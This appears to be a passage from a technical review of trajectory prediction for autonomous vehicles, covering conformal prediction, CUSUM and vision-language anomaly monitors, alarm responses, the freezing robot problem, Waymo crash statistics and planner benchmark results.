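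For road vehicles, the choice between the two approaches depends on what engineers know beforehand. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method requires a safe initial radius and limits on how strongly people react, and it provides a guarantee for every round. Binny and Dixit's method doesn't require the safe radius or numerical limits, although their proof assumes that reactions are weak enough for the process to settle. But the vehicle has no safety margin in the first round, so that round could take place only in simulation.

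### Calculating errors for today's conditions

Other road users' behavior can also change for reasons unrelated to the ego vehicle, such as heavier traffic or poor visibility. In *When Environments Shift* (February 2026), Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues assume that the vehicle can measure some sign of the change, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce the prediction errors expected at each value of that measure. On the road, the vehicle measures the current value, generates 500 to 1,000 artificial errors and calculates a radius from them. It then adds an allowance for the difference between artificial and real errors.

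The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other road users, whose destinations lay further to the side in each successive one of ten environments. The program measured these road users' average sideways speed. Its generative model had been trained on only five of the environments.

With the allowance, coverage reached the 90% target in all ten environments and the vehicle had almost no collisions. A radius calculated from the original conditions led to frequent violations of the safe distance when the vehicle followed one fixed plan. Using artificial errors without the allowance also led to some violations. When the vehicle replanned at every step, it had fewer collisions even with poor coverage, because it could correct its path before a wrong forecast caused one.

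The ten environments differed along a single, smoothly changing scale, and the five new ones were close to those used in training, so the test was much easier than handling a kind of behaviour that nobody has recorded. Rahaman and colleagues' method also needs some real errors from current or similar conditions to estimate the allowance. If two situations produce the same sideways speed but different behaviour, the program will treat them alike.

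Generating the artificial errors also slows planning from 42 ms per step to as much as half a second, which is a dangerous delay in an emergency. An operator could avoid this delay by calculating the radii beforehand for a range of conditions.

Rahaman and colleagues leave road users' reactions to the ego vehicle for future work, so their guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who crosses because the vehicle has slowed down.

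## Detecting unfamiliar behaviour while driving

A single large prediction error may be chance, but several in a row suggest that the predictor no longer fits the traffic, perhaps because snow has changed how people drive. Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the safety margin in both cases. A *monitor* is a program that distinguishes between these cases and raises an alarm when the predictor seems to have stopped working, so that the planner can rely less on the predictions.

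### Adding up evidence of a change

The standard test for a lasting change is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. After each new prediction error e, the program updates a running total S:

S = max(0, previous S + ln(g(e)/f(e))).

Here f(e) is how likely an error of that size is in familiar traffic, and g(e) is how likely it is after a change. The logarithm is positive if the error fits the changed traffic better and negative if it fits familiar traffic better. The program raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b. It never lets S fall below zero, because a long uneventful drive would otherwise build up a large negative total that new evidence would have to cancel.

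Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m and a mean that rises from 2 m in familiar traffic to 3 m after a change. The logarithm then simplifies to e − 2.5. In this series, the change comes after step 5.

| Step | Error | Evidence added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 m | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 m | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.6 m | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 m | −0.6 | 0.5 |
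| 5 | 2.1 m | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 3.4 m | +0.9 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.9 m | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 3.8 m | +1.3 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 3.2 m | +0.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 m | +1.2 | 4.6 |

A threshold of 1 gives a false alarm at step 3. A threshold of 2 avoids the false alarm and detects the change at step 8. A threshold of 4 doesn't detect the change until step 10.

*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to trajectory prediction. By the theorem it uses, a threshold of b gives at most one false alarm in exp(b) steps on average. The detection delay is roughly b/D steps, where D is the average evidence that each step adds after the change. In the example D is 0.5, so a threshold of 7 gives at most one false alarm in about 1,100 steps (under two minutes at ten steps a second) and detects the change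 in about 14 steps. Raising the threshold to 12.8 reduces false alarms to at most one in ten hours but increases the delay to about 26 steps. If the mean error rose by only 0.5 m, D would be 0.125 and every delay would be four times as long.

In one test, Guo and colleagues altered a recorded vehicle's track from step 490, and the total reached a threshold of 7 at step 504. They also compared methods over 10,000 trials on ApolloScape, a dataset of city traffic, with every method set to the same false-alarm rate. CUSUM took 3 steps to detect the change when it had accurate distributions for the errors before and after it, and 8 with rough approximations of them. A simpler method, which looks for a single error far from the recent average, took 15.

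### Separate thresholds for easy and difficult traffic

Prediction errors also vary in familiar traffic. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that errors in three datasets fall into a low group and a high group. The high group made up 6% to 19% of errors on American highways in the NGSIM dataset, depending on the predictor. It made up 33% to 40% in nuScenes and 23% to 42% in ApolloScape. A test with a single threshold may therefore raise false alarms at a busy junction or react slowly on a quiet highway.

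Their program assigns each new error to the group it more likely came from, and keeps a separate total and threshold for each group. In simulated sequences that tended to stay in one group for a while before switching, it reduced the detection delay from 18.7 steps with ordinary CUSUM to 11.2, and increased the average time between false alarms from about 1,200 to 2,200 steps. In sequences that never switched, the delay hardly changed (12.3 to 11.8 steps).

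In another test, the delay was 8.2 steps when the program had the exact distribution of abnormal errors, and 12.4 when it assumed only that they would be larger than normal. The false-alarm rate was about 3.5% in both cases. By the paper's definition, that is one false alarm in about 29 steps, which is hard to reconcile with one in 2,200.

The delay in seconds depends on how long a step is. A delay of 8.2 steps lasts 0.8 s at ten steps a second, but 4.1 s in nuScenes, which labels positions only twice a second. The vehicle also has to wait for each forecast period to end before it can score the forecast, as with adaptive conformal prediction. The published delays seem to leave out this wait.

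The changes in these tests were also artificial. Guo and Su used an algorithm to alter recorded tracks in physically possible ways chosen to mislead the predictor. Real behaviour, such as a pedestrian turning back halfway across the road, may cause quite different prediction errors.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) tests pairs of successive errors instead. This can reveal that traffic has begun to switch more often between being easy and difficult to predict, even if the errors are no larger than before. With the threshold set to detect 95% of abnormal cases, the new method wrongly flagged 24% of normal cases on highways and 39% in ApolloScape, compared with 36% and 51% for the 2025 method. At that detection rate, either method would constantly interrupt ordinary driving.

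### Errors that matter to the planner

Many of the errors that trigger these alarms are harmless. A distant car can end up 10 m from its forecast position without affecting the ego vehicle's path. If a pedestrian takes one step beyond the kerb where the forecast ended, the error is only about 0.7 m, but the pedestrian may be in front of the vehicle.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore monitor the planner's penalty instead of the distance. The planner already calculates this penalty for many sampled forecasts. At each forecast moment, the detector calculates the penalty for what actually happened and raises an alarm if it is higher than nearly all the predicted penalties, for example 95 out of 100. So the alarm goes off when a car unexpectedly turns towards the ego vehicle, but not when it turns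 away.

Farid and colleagues tested this on 2,568 forecast periods from the nuPlan driving dataset, 3.5% of which they had labelled by hand as containing a harmful error. At its best setting, the detector missed 7.9% of the harmful errors and wrongly flagged 8.4% of the other periods. A detector based only on how improbable the road user's movement was missed 24.5% and wrongly flagged 45.9%. But harmful errors are so rare that even the better detector would give about 208 false alarms for 83 correct ones. Comparing the penalties takes less than 0.1 ms.

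*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) describes a program that measures, after the drive, how much harm prediction errors caused. The program scores every path the planner could have chosen, using the movements other road users actually made. *Regret* is the difference in score between the best path and the one the vehicle took.

Plain scores are hard to compare between scenes. In one simulated scene, the ego vehicle crashed after starting a lane change because it predicted that a stopped truck would move off. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic at a junction. The plain regret was almost the same, at 11.4 for the crash and 11.7 for the swerve. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert each score into a probability, using the earlier formula for human choices with β set to 1 and candidate paths in place of a person's actions. They define regret as P(best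 path) − P(chosen path). If braking, slowing and holding speed score 0, −1 and −3 in hindsight, their probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4%, so a vehicle that held its speed has a regret of 0.67. On this scale, the crash had a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

Among 96 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, the 20 with the largest displacement errors overlapped by only 35% with the 20 with the highest regret. In one scene that was in the top 20 only for displacement error, the main fault was a repeated forecast that a faraway car would change lanes.

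Farid and colleagues' detector flagged all 96 scenes. Nakamura and colleagues suggest this was because the simulated drivers behaved differently from the recorded drivers in the training data, so the real penalties kept falling outside the predicted range. The detector can therefore show that a predictor is failing in a new place, but may not show which of the predictor's errors are dangerous.

Regret can't provide a warning during the drive, because calculating it requires the true outcome. It can help engineers choose which scenes to use when retraining the predictor. Nakamura and colleagues set aside 20 scenes for testing, three of them with high regret, and retrained the predictor on different selections from the other 76. The table shows the results for the three high-regret test scenes.

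| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | 0.019 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | 0.016 |
| All 76 | 1.2 | 0.013 |

Retraining on the high-regret scenes cut the collision cost by 65% and regret by 53%. Retraining on random scenes reduced regret just as much, but cut the collision cost by only a third. Using all 76 scenes worked best, so the advantage of selecting by regret is needing less training data. Three test scenes are too few to show how large that advantage would be on real roads.

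### Disagreement between models

Monitors that use prediction errors can give a warning only after the outcome is known. An *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately for the same task, can give one as soon as it makes its forecasts. Suppose five predictors give one pedestrian a 4% to 6% chance of crossing, and another pedestrian chances of 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 70%. The wide spread for the second pedestrian suggests that the training data contained few similar cases.

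Filos, Tigkas and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* When their driving models disagreed about a plan, the vehicle could choose the plan that scored best under the most pessimistic model, or ask a human expert for a demonstration.

Running several models takes more computation than running one. Guo and Su measured 38.7 ms for an ensemble and 5.1 ms for a single predictor with their error test. Models trained on the same recordings can also make the same mistake. If nobody in the recordings turned back halfway across a road, all five predictors may predict that a pedestrian will keep walking. Newer methods often estimate uncertainty from a single network, which takes less computation but can also miss behaviour absent from the recordings.

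### Vision-language models as monitors

A *vision-language model* takes in images and text and produces text. It can use general knowledge that a trajectory predictor lacks, such as the fact that a stop sign printed on a billboard doesn't apply to traffic. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) applies these models to real driving data to detect familiar objects in unusual and possibly dangerous contexts.

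Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a model that runs beside the driving software and triggers a fallback. They tested it on clips from practice material for the British hazard perception test, using five frames from each five-second window. The model took about 0.5 s to answer and detected 77% of hazards, but 62% of its alarms were false. Their safety targets were to detect at least 90% of hazards with no more than 20% false alarms. A slightly faster, compressed version missed 89% of the hazards.

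*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a vehicle's action fits the scene. A vision-language model uses video from before the outcome to determine whether a driver should continue, slow, stop or wait, then compares that answer with what the vehicle did. The method detected 77% of the inappropriate actions in a set of 235 computer-generated clips and wrongly flagged 12% of the appropriate ones.

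A variant that used a decision time marked by hand for each clip detected 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign. But it detected only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. It took a median of 46.9 s to answer, so at present the method is useful only for reviewing recordings.

Some driving models also produce written explanations of their plans, which a monitor can check even when there is no separate trajectory prediction. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 explanations from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and the accompanying paths. They judged a third of the explanations unreliable, mostly for describing something that wasn't in the scene. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the path. For example, one described a lane change, but the path turned into the kerb. Seven of those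 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%).

A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, and Yu and colleagues built an automatic check that found most of the unsafe mismatches, though with many false alarms. But people had first filtered out the unreliable explanations by hand, which a vehicle can't do while driving. The check also can't detect a wrong forecast if the explanation and the path are both based on it.

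### Responding to an alarm

An alarm helps only if the vehicle still has time to act. The table shows how long some responses take at 30 mph, assuming the half-second brake delay used earlier and hard braking at 7 m/s². The ten-second figure for the remote operator is only illustrative.

| Response | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Plan again with wider margins | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| Slow gently to 20 mph, at 2 m/s² | 2.7 s | 32 m |
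| Stop with hard braking | 2.4 s | 19.5 m |
| Wait for a remote operator's answer | 10 s | 134 m |

Detection delay adds to the stopping distance. At ten steps a second, the 2025 error test's shortest delay adds 0.8 s and 11 m, so the vehicle needs about 30 m to detect the change and stop. At two steps a second, the delay adds 4.1 s and 55 m, so the vehicle needs about 74 m. Runwal and colleagues' model adds at least 0.5 s and 7 m. These figures exclude the time needed to score a forecast or collect enough video.

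Like model confidence, these error monitors react too slowly when a pedestrian suddenly steps out close to the vehicle, so the vehicle still needs its fail-safe trajectory. They are better suited to conditions that last for minutes, such as snow or an unfamiliar town, where slowing down after the first few wrong forecasts can prevent a later collision.

A planner can allow for a slow monitor in advance. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) combines a quick anomaly score at every step with a slower language model that reasons about the scene, and its planner assumes a maximum response time for the language model. If that maximum is 0.5 s, a vehicle at 30 mph has to keep about 26 m clear to stop, compared with 19.5 m with no delay.

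Guo and Su leave the choice of response to future work. Guo and colleagues suggest an alarm with several thresholds. In the example series, the vehicle could widen its margins and slow gently at a total of 2, and switch to its fallback at 4. A false alarm at the lower threshold would delay the vehicle slightly, whereas hard braking could lead to a rear-end collision like those involving Zoox's test vehicles.

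Handing control to a person takes more time than most of these situations allow. In Tempe, even a supervisor in the driver's seat reacted too late, and a robotaxi has no one in that seat. A remote operator can help once the vehicle has stopped or is moving very slowly, for example by deciding how it should get past an obstruction.

The vehicle also needs a rule for when to rely on its predictor again. Guo and Su's 2025 program resets its totals to zero after an alarm, but the predictor may still be failing. If it is, a planner that returned to normal driving at the reset would use bad forecasts for at least about eight more steps before the next alarm.

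## What caution costs in traffic

A planner that resumes using its forecasts too soon after an alarm risks a collision. Waiting too long holds up traffic, and drivers behind may not expect the vehicle to stop. Driving 500 m beside parked cars takes 160 s at the 7 mph that a strict guarantee requires, compared with 37 s at 30 mph.

### When every path is blocked

Roboticists call the extreme case the *freezing robot problem*. *Frozone* (2020), which presents a method for moving robots through crowds, describes a robot that halts or moves back and forth indefinitely when it meets pedestrians. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes the problem partly to an "uncertainty explosion", in which the robot's predictions of where each person could go widen until together they cover every path.

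How soon this happens depends on the planning horizon and the assumed acceleration. Suppose a pedestrian is standing on the pavement 1 m from the kerb, and the planner doesn't assume that they will stay there. The ego vehicle is 2 m wide and travels at 13.4 m/s in the 3.5 m lane beside the kerb, so the pedestrian's region blocks its path once it extends more than 1.5 m into the lane. If the pedestrian's body radius is 0.35 m, the path is blocked once they could have moved more than 2.15 m. The vehicle can pass only if it reaches the pedestrian's position before then. The table ignores the vehicle's length.

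| Assumed acceleration | Time until the lane is blocked | Furthest pedestrian the vehicle can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s² | 2.7 s | 36 m ahead |
| 1.0 m/s² | 2.1 s | 28 m ahead |
| 3.0 m/s² | 1.2 s | 16 m ahead |

With a 2 s horizon, the planned path is 27 m long, and a pedestrian can block it only at the highest of the three pedestrian accelerations. With a 4 s horizon, the path is 54 m long, and a pedestrian near its far end blocks it at all three. If the whole path must be clear, the vehicle has to slow down. It then takes longer to reach the pedestrian, so the area the pedestrian could reach has more time to grow. At 5 m/s, even with the lowest acceleration, the vehicle could pass a pedestrian only if they were within 13 m.

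A verification layer avoids much of this, because it applies the worst case only to the first part of the path and to a fallback that may stop short of the pedestrian.

Better forecasts of each person don't necessarily solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* cites earlier work arguing that a robot that doesn't model how people cooperate with it can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. For example, when an ego vehicle waits to join a dense lane of traffic, a forecast that leaves out its effect on other drivers may correctly show no gap, although a driver would open one if the vehicle edged forward.

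*Frozone* steers a robot around areas where pedestrians are likely to trap it, and is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre. A car in a lane seldom has room to steer around them.

### Speed and collisions in planner tests

A test has to measure both collisions and progress, because a parked vehicle would score perfectly on collisions alone. In the cut-in experiment described earlier, fixed limits on acceleration prevented every collision but made the vehicle about a fifth slower than when it used predicted positions alone.

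*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) compared two planners in 50 simulated scenes, each 15 s long. The scenes were chosen from the nuPlan dataset because the ego vehicle and another road user would reach the same place at nearly the same time. One planner used only the most likely forecast for each road user, while the other, a contingency planner, allowed for several. The study tested each planner with several predictors, including an "oracle" that supplied the road users' actual recorded movements.

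| Predictor | Most likely forecast only: speed and collision rate | Contingency planner: speed and collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 9.2 m/s, 12% | 8.6 m/s, 2% |
| MTR | 8.9 m/s, 12% | 8.4 m/s, 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 9.2 m/s, 16% | 8.2 m/s, 2% |
| AutoBot | 9.5 m/s, 14% | 8.2 m/s, 8% |
| Simple motion rules | 8.9 m/s, 18% | 7.9 m/s, 4% |

The contingency planner had fewer collisions whichever predictor it used, but it was 6% to 14% slower in these rows and its ride was somewhat jerkier. At the speeds measured with the oracle predictor, a 5 km trip would take 581 s instead of 543 s. The difference on a real trip would probably be smaller because most driving involves less interaction than these scenes.

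With 50 scenes, one collision is 2%, so the difference between 2% and 8% is only three collisions. The difference between the planners is more reliable because it appears with every predictor. Preparing for several futures can't explain all of it, because the contingency planner still had one collision instead of six with the oracle, which gives only one future. Its method of finding free corridors through traffic probably helped too.

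Open-loop tests can't measure this trade-off. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, points out that the recording fixes how far the vehicle gets in these tests. In closed-loop simulation, one of its two driving models completed 80% of the route. The other, slower model completed 76% but committed proportionally fewer infractions. Their overall scores were too close to rank one above the other.

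### Vehicles that other drivers hit

On public roads, over-caution can lead other road users to hit the autonomous vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymo vehicles that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo reported these crashes to NHTSA between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, during which its vehicles probably drove more than 100 million miles.

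In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Stopped in a line of cars | 1 |

Understanding AI concludes that other drivers caused most of the 78 crashes, and that when Waymo's vehicles did make mistakes, they were almost always being too cautious. In the most dramatic case, in October 2025, a routing error sent a vehicle onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. After more than two minutes, an SUV driver who was trying to get around the stopped vehicle collided with a pickup, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Palo Alto, a vehicle stopped partway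 through a right turn to yield to a cyclist who was crossing against a red light, and the cyclist rode into its side.

Two of the rear-end crashes may have followed *phantom braking*, which is braking for a hazard that isn't there. In one, the Waymo stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby. In the other, the car began to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights for reasons Waymo didn't explain. Uber suppressed emergency braking in Tempe to avoid such false alarms.

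These cases are evidence that stopping can be dangerous, but few of them clearly involve prediction. The freeway stop began with a routing error, and a false detection of an emergency vehicle is a perception fault. The six crashes while yielding come closest to involving prediction, but an inattentive driver may hit a vehicle even when it has to stop for a real pedestrian. To identify needless braking, an investigator would have to know how hard the vehicle braked, what it had predicted and whether the hazard was real.

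It also helps to know how often human drivers are hit from behind. In *Rise of the machines*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared human drivers' crash rates with Waymo's over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. Because Waymo reports bumps that most drivers wouldn't, they read each account and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

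Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers'. With only 13 such crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Two-vehicle crashes in which the Waymo vehicle was rear-ended still made up 20% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers, because Waymo's rates for most other kinds of crash were even further below the human rates. For example, Waymo's vehicles hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often. The large share of rear-end strikes is therefore poor evidence of excessive braking. The lower rate doesn't rule out excessive braking either, since careful driving the rest of the time could offset the effect of some needless stops.

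### Waymo's overall record

Waymo estimates that over more than 270 million miles to the end of June 2026, its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. It puts the reduction in injury crashes at 841, which implies about 185 instead of roughly 1,025. Waymo reported the same 82% in an earlier update, and Teoh and colleagues independently found a reduction of 81% in a smaller sample.

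These figures would count an injury to someone who ran into a Waymo that had stopped needlessly, so they include some of the harm from over-caution, but they leave out lost time. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports Philip Koopman's criticism that overall safety figures can understate traffic jams, unusual cases and minor incidents. In early March 2026, for example, a Waymo in Miami stopped across a highway on-ramp because of construction, and a passenger said it stayed there for 45 minutes. The delay doesn't add to an injury rate because nobody crashed.

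The figures also don't measure how good the forecasts are. Teoh and colleagues note that the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. An automated vehicle is never drunk or distracted by a phone, so it can have fewer crashes than people do even if its predictor is mediocre. A planner that leaves wide margins can also avoid crashes despite many wrong forecasts.

### Perfect forecasts and more candidate paths

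If better forecasts let a planner use smaller margins, the vehicle could be both faster and safer. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) tested how much planners would gain from perfect forecasts. It used two sets of simulated scenes. Val14 has 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes, and interPlan has 80 difficult ones that include jaywalkers, parked vehicles in the way and lane changes in dense traffic. Planners received a score from 0 to 100 that combines collisions, progress, comfort and other measures.

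In separate tests, each planner used its own forecasts, perfect forecasts or no forecasts. Other vehicles reacted to the ego vehicle, so a perfect forecast had to include how they would respond to the ego vehicle's plan. The table shows results for three of the planners.

| Planner | Val14: own, perfect, no forecasts | interPlan: own, perfect, no forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68, 64, 55 | 37, 25, 22 |
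| DIPP | 78, 79, 57 | 21, 13, 13 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 81, 81, 51 | 21, 19, 13 |

Removing the forecasts made all three planners much worse, but perfect forecasts hardly helped in ordinary scenes and lowered the scores in difficult ones. DTPP still had fewer collisions on interPlan with perfect forecasts, so it must have lost points elsewhere. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that these planners don't use forecasts effectively. This may be because the planners had learned to work with their own predictors' errors, so accurate forecasts were unfamiliar input.

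Giving a planner paths into other lanes helped more. A simple planner called PDM generates 15 candidate paths along its present lane by combining five speeds with three sideways positions. It assumes that other road users keep their velocity, and picks the path with the best score. It scored 42 on interPlan, and 43 when given 60 candidates in the same lane. When Distelzweig and colleagues instead added paths into the other lanes along the route, again for a total of 60, it scored 64. Its Val14 score fell slightly, from 92.3 to 91.6.

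A vehicle can therefore get stuck even when its forecasts are good. If a parked van blocks the lane and every candidate path stays in that lane, the best choice is to stop. The result may overstate the benefit in real traffic, because interPlan awards points for lane changes and PDM chooses paths using a formula close to the benchmark's. Most simulated drivers also followed a simple car-following rule, so the predictor had little unusual behaviour to forecast.

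### Forecasts with better uncertainty estimates

A planner that uses the whole range of a forecast should benefit more from accurate uncertainty. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested this with a planner that stays outside an ellipse around each predicted position of another vehicle. The ellipse is large enough to contain that vehicle with a chosen probability, so a less certain forecast leaves the planner less road to use.

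The study compared three predictors. Two of them, Trajectron++ and HAICU, are closely related, but HAICU can also account for how sure the detection software is of an object's class, such as car or pedestrian. The third assumed constant velocity with a small, fixed uncertainty. In closed-loop simulation, the vehicle planned either 3 s or 8 s ahead. Progress is the distance the vehicle covered as a share of the distance a human driver covered, and time to collision is calculated as if everyone kept their present velocity.

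| Predictor and horizon | Progress | Time to collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, 3 s | 0.85 | 0.89 s | 0.64 |
| HAICU, 3 s | 0.73 | 1.44 s | 0.72 |
| Constant velocity, 3 s | 0.78 | 0.71 s | 0.70 |
| Trajectron++, 8 s | 0.43 | 1.19 s | 0.55 |
| HAICU, 8 s | 0.68 | 2.52 s | 0.79 |
| Constant velocity, 8 s | 0.77 | 1.69 s | 0.72 |

With the longer horizon, progress with Trajectron++ fell by half. The published entropies, which measure how spread out the forecasts are, imply that its typical ellipse covered about 150 times as much ground at 8 s as at 3 s. HAICU's ellipse grew about 32-fold, and its progress hardly changed. This looks like freezing, but the size of the ellipses can't fully explain it, because shrinking Trajectron++'s ellipses to a quarter of their area raised progress only from 0.47 to 0.51. Shah and colleagues suggest that Trajectron++ also put its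 ellipses in the wrong places, for example by failing to predict that a car would turn right.

HAICU had the best score at 8 s even though its forecast positions were the least accurate of the three. Its average displacement error, using the best of five forecasts, was 5.7 m, compared with 4.7 m for Trajectron++ and 3.9 m for constant velocity. For this kind of planner, a realistic spread of forecast positions seems to matter more than how precisely the forecast is centred.

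Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's advantage to better calibration, but the evidence is mixed. HAICU assigned higher probability to what happened, yet its calibration error was the same as Trajectron++'s at 8 s (0.13) and slightly higher at 3 s (0.19 versus 0.17). The nuPlan data also lacked the class probabilities that HAICU was designed to use, so the test couldn't isolate their effect.

Shrinking HAICU's ellipses to a quarter of their area raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 and cut the time to collision from 3.19 s to 2.27 s. Both changes fit the expected trade of safety for speed, but they are smaller than the combined statistical error. Enlarging the ellipses didn't make the vehicle safer. At five times the original area, the time to collision was 2.04 s and the overall score fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

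### Why accuracy gains can disappear

A more accurate predictor changes how the ego vehicle drives, and other road users then behave differently from how they did in the recorded data. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this the *dynamics gap* in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* They tested eight predictors in a simulator where other road users reacted to the ego vehicle. Errors measured while the vehicle was driving were a much better guide to driving performance, a combined measure of safety, speed and comfort, than errors on recorded data, which were a poor one. They estimate that the dynamics gap accounted for 77% of the mismatch between recorded-data errors and driving performance with a simple planner, and 70% with a more advanced one.

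Slow predictors also leave the planner less time to choose an action. With about 0.03 s of computing time per step, the advanced planner scored 0.75 with a constant-velocity forecast and 0.62 with HiVT, a neural network that took 24 times as long to run. When the simulator allowed one second per step, the scores were 0.76 and 0.75. Faster computers would reduce this loss, but a planner may run its predictor many times while comparing possible actions.

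Bouzidi and colleagues found a similar mismatch even though the other road users in their test followed recorded paths and couldn't react, so the dynamics gap can't be the only cause. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and was slightly less accurate on recorded data, but it scored 0.85 with the contingency planner, compared with 0.82 for MTR. That planner's performance declined once the average displacement error exceeded about 1.3 m, but below that level a few centimetres of extra accuracy made little difference.

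Abrupt changes in a forecast can matter more than small errors. AutoBot's successive forecasts changed about twice as much as MTR's, and it scored among the lowest with the planner that used only the most likely path. If several paths have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change can make a different one the most likely, and the vehicle may brake for a lane change at one moment and ignore it the next. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between this instability and driving performance, so its importance probably depends on the planner.

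Average distance can also miss the part of a path that causes a crash. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that, in simulation, a driving model's plans for the ego vehicle were closer to the human driver's path in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m away) than in completed runs (2.0 m). A correction that changed the average distance by only centimetres raised the closed-loop score by 16.5 points for that model and 9.5 for UniAD, even though UniAD's corrected plans were slightly further from the human path.
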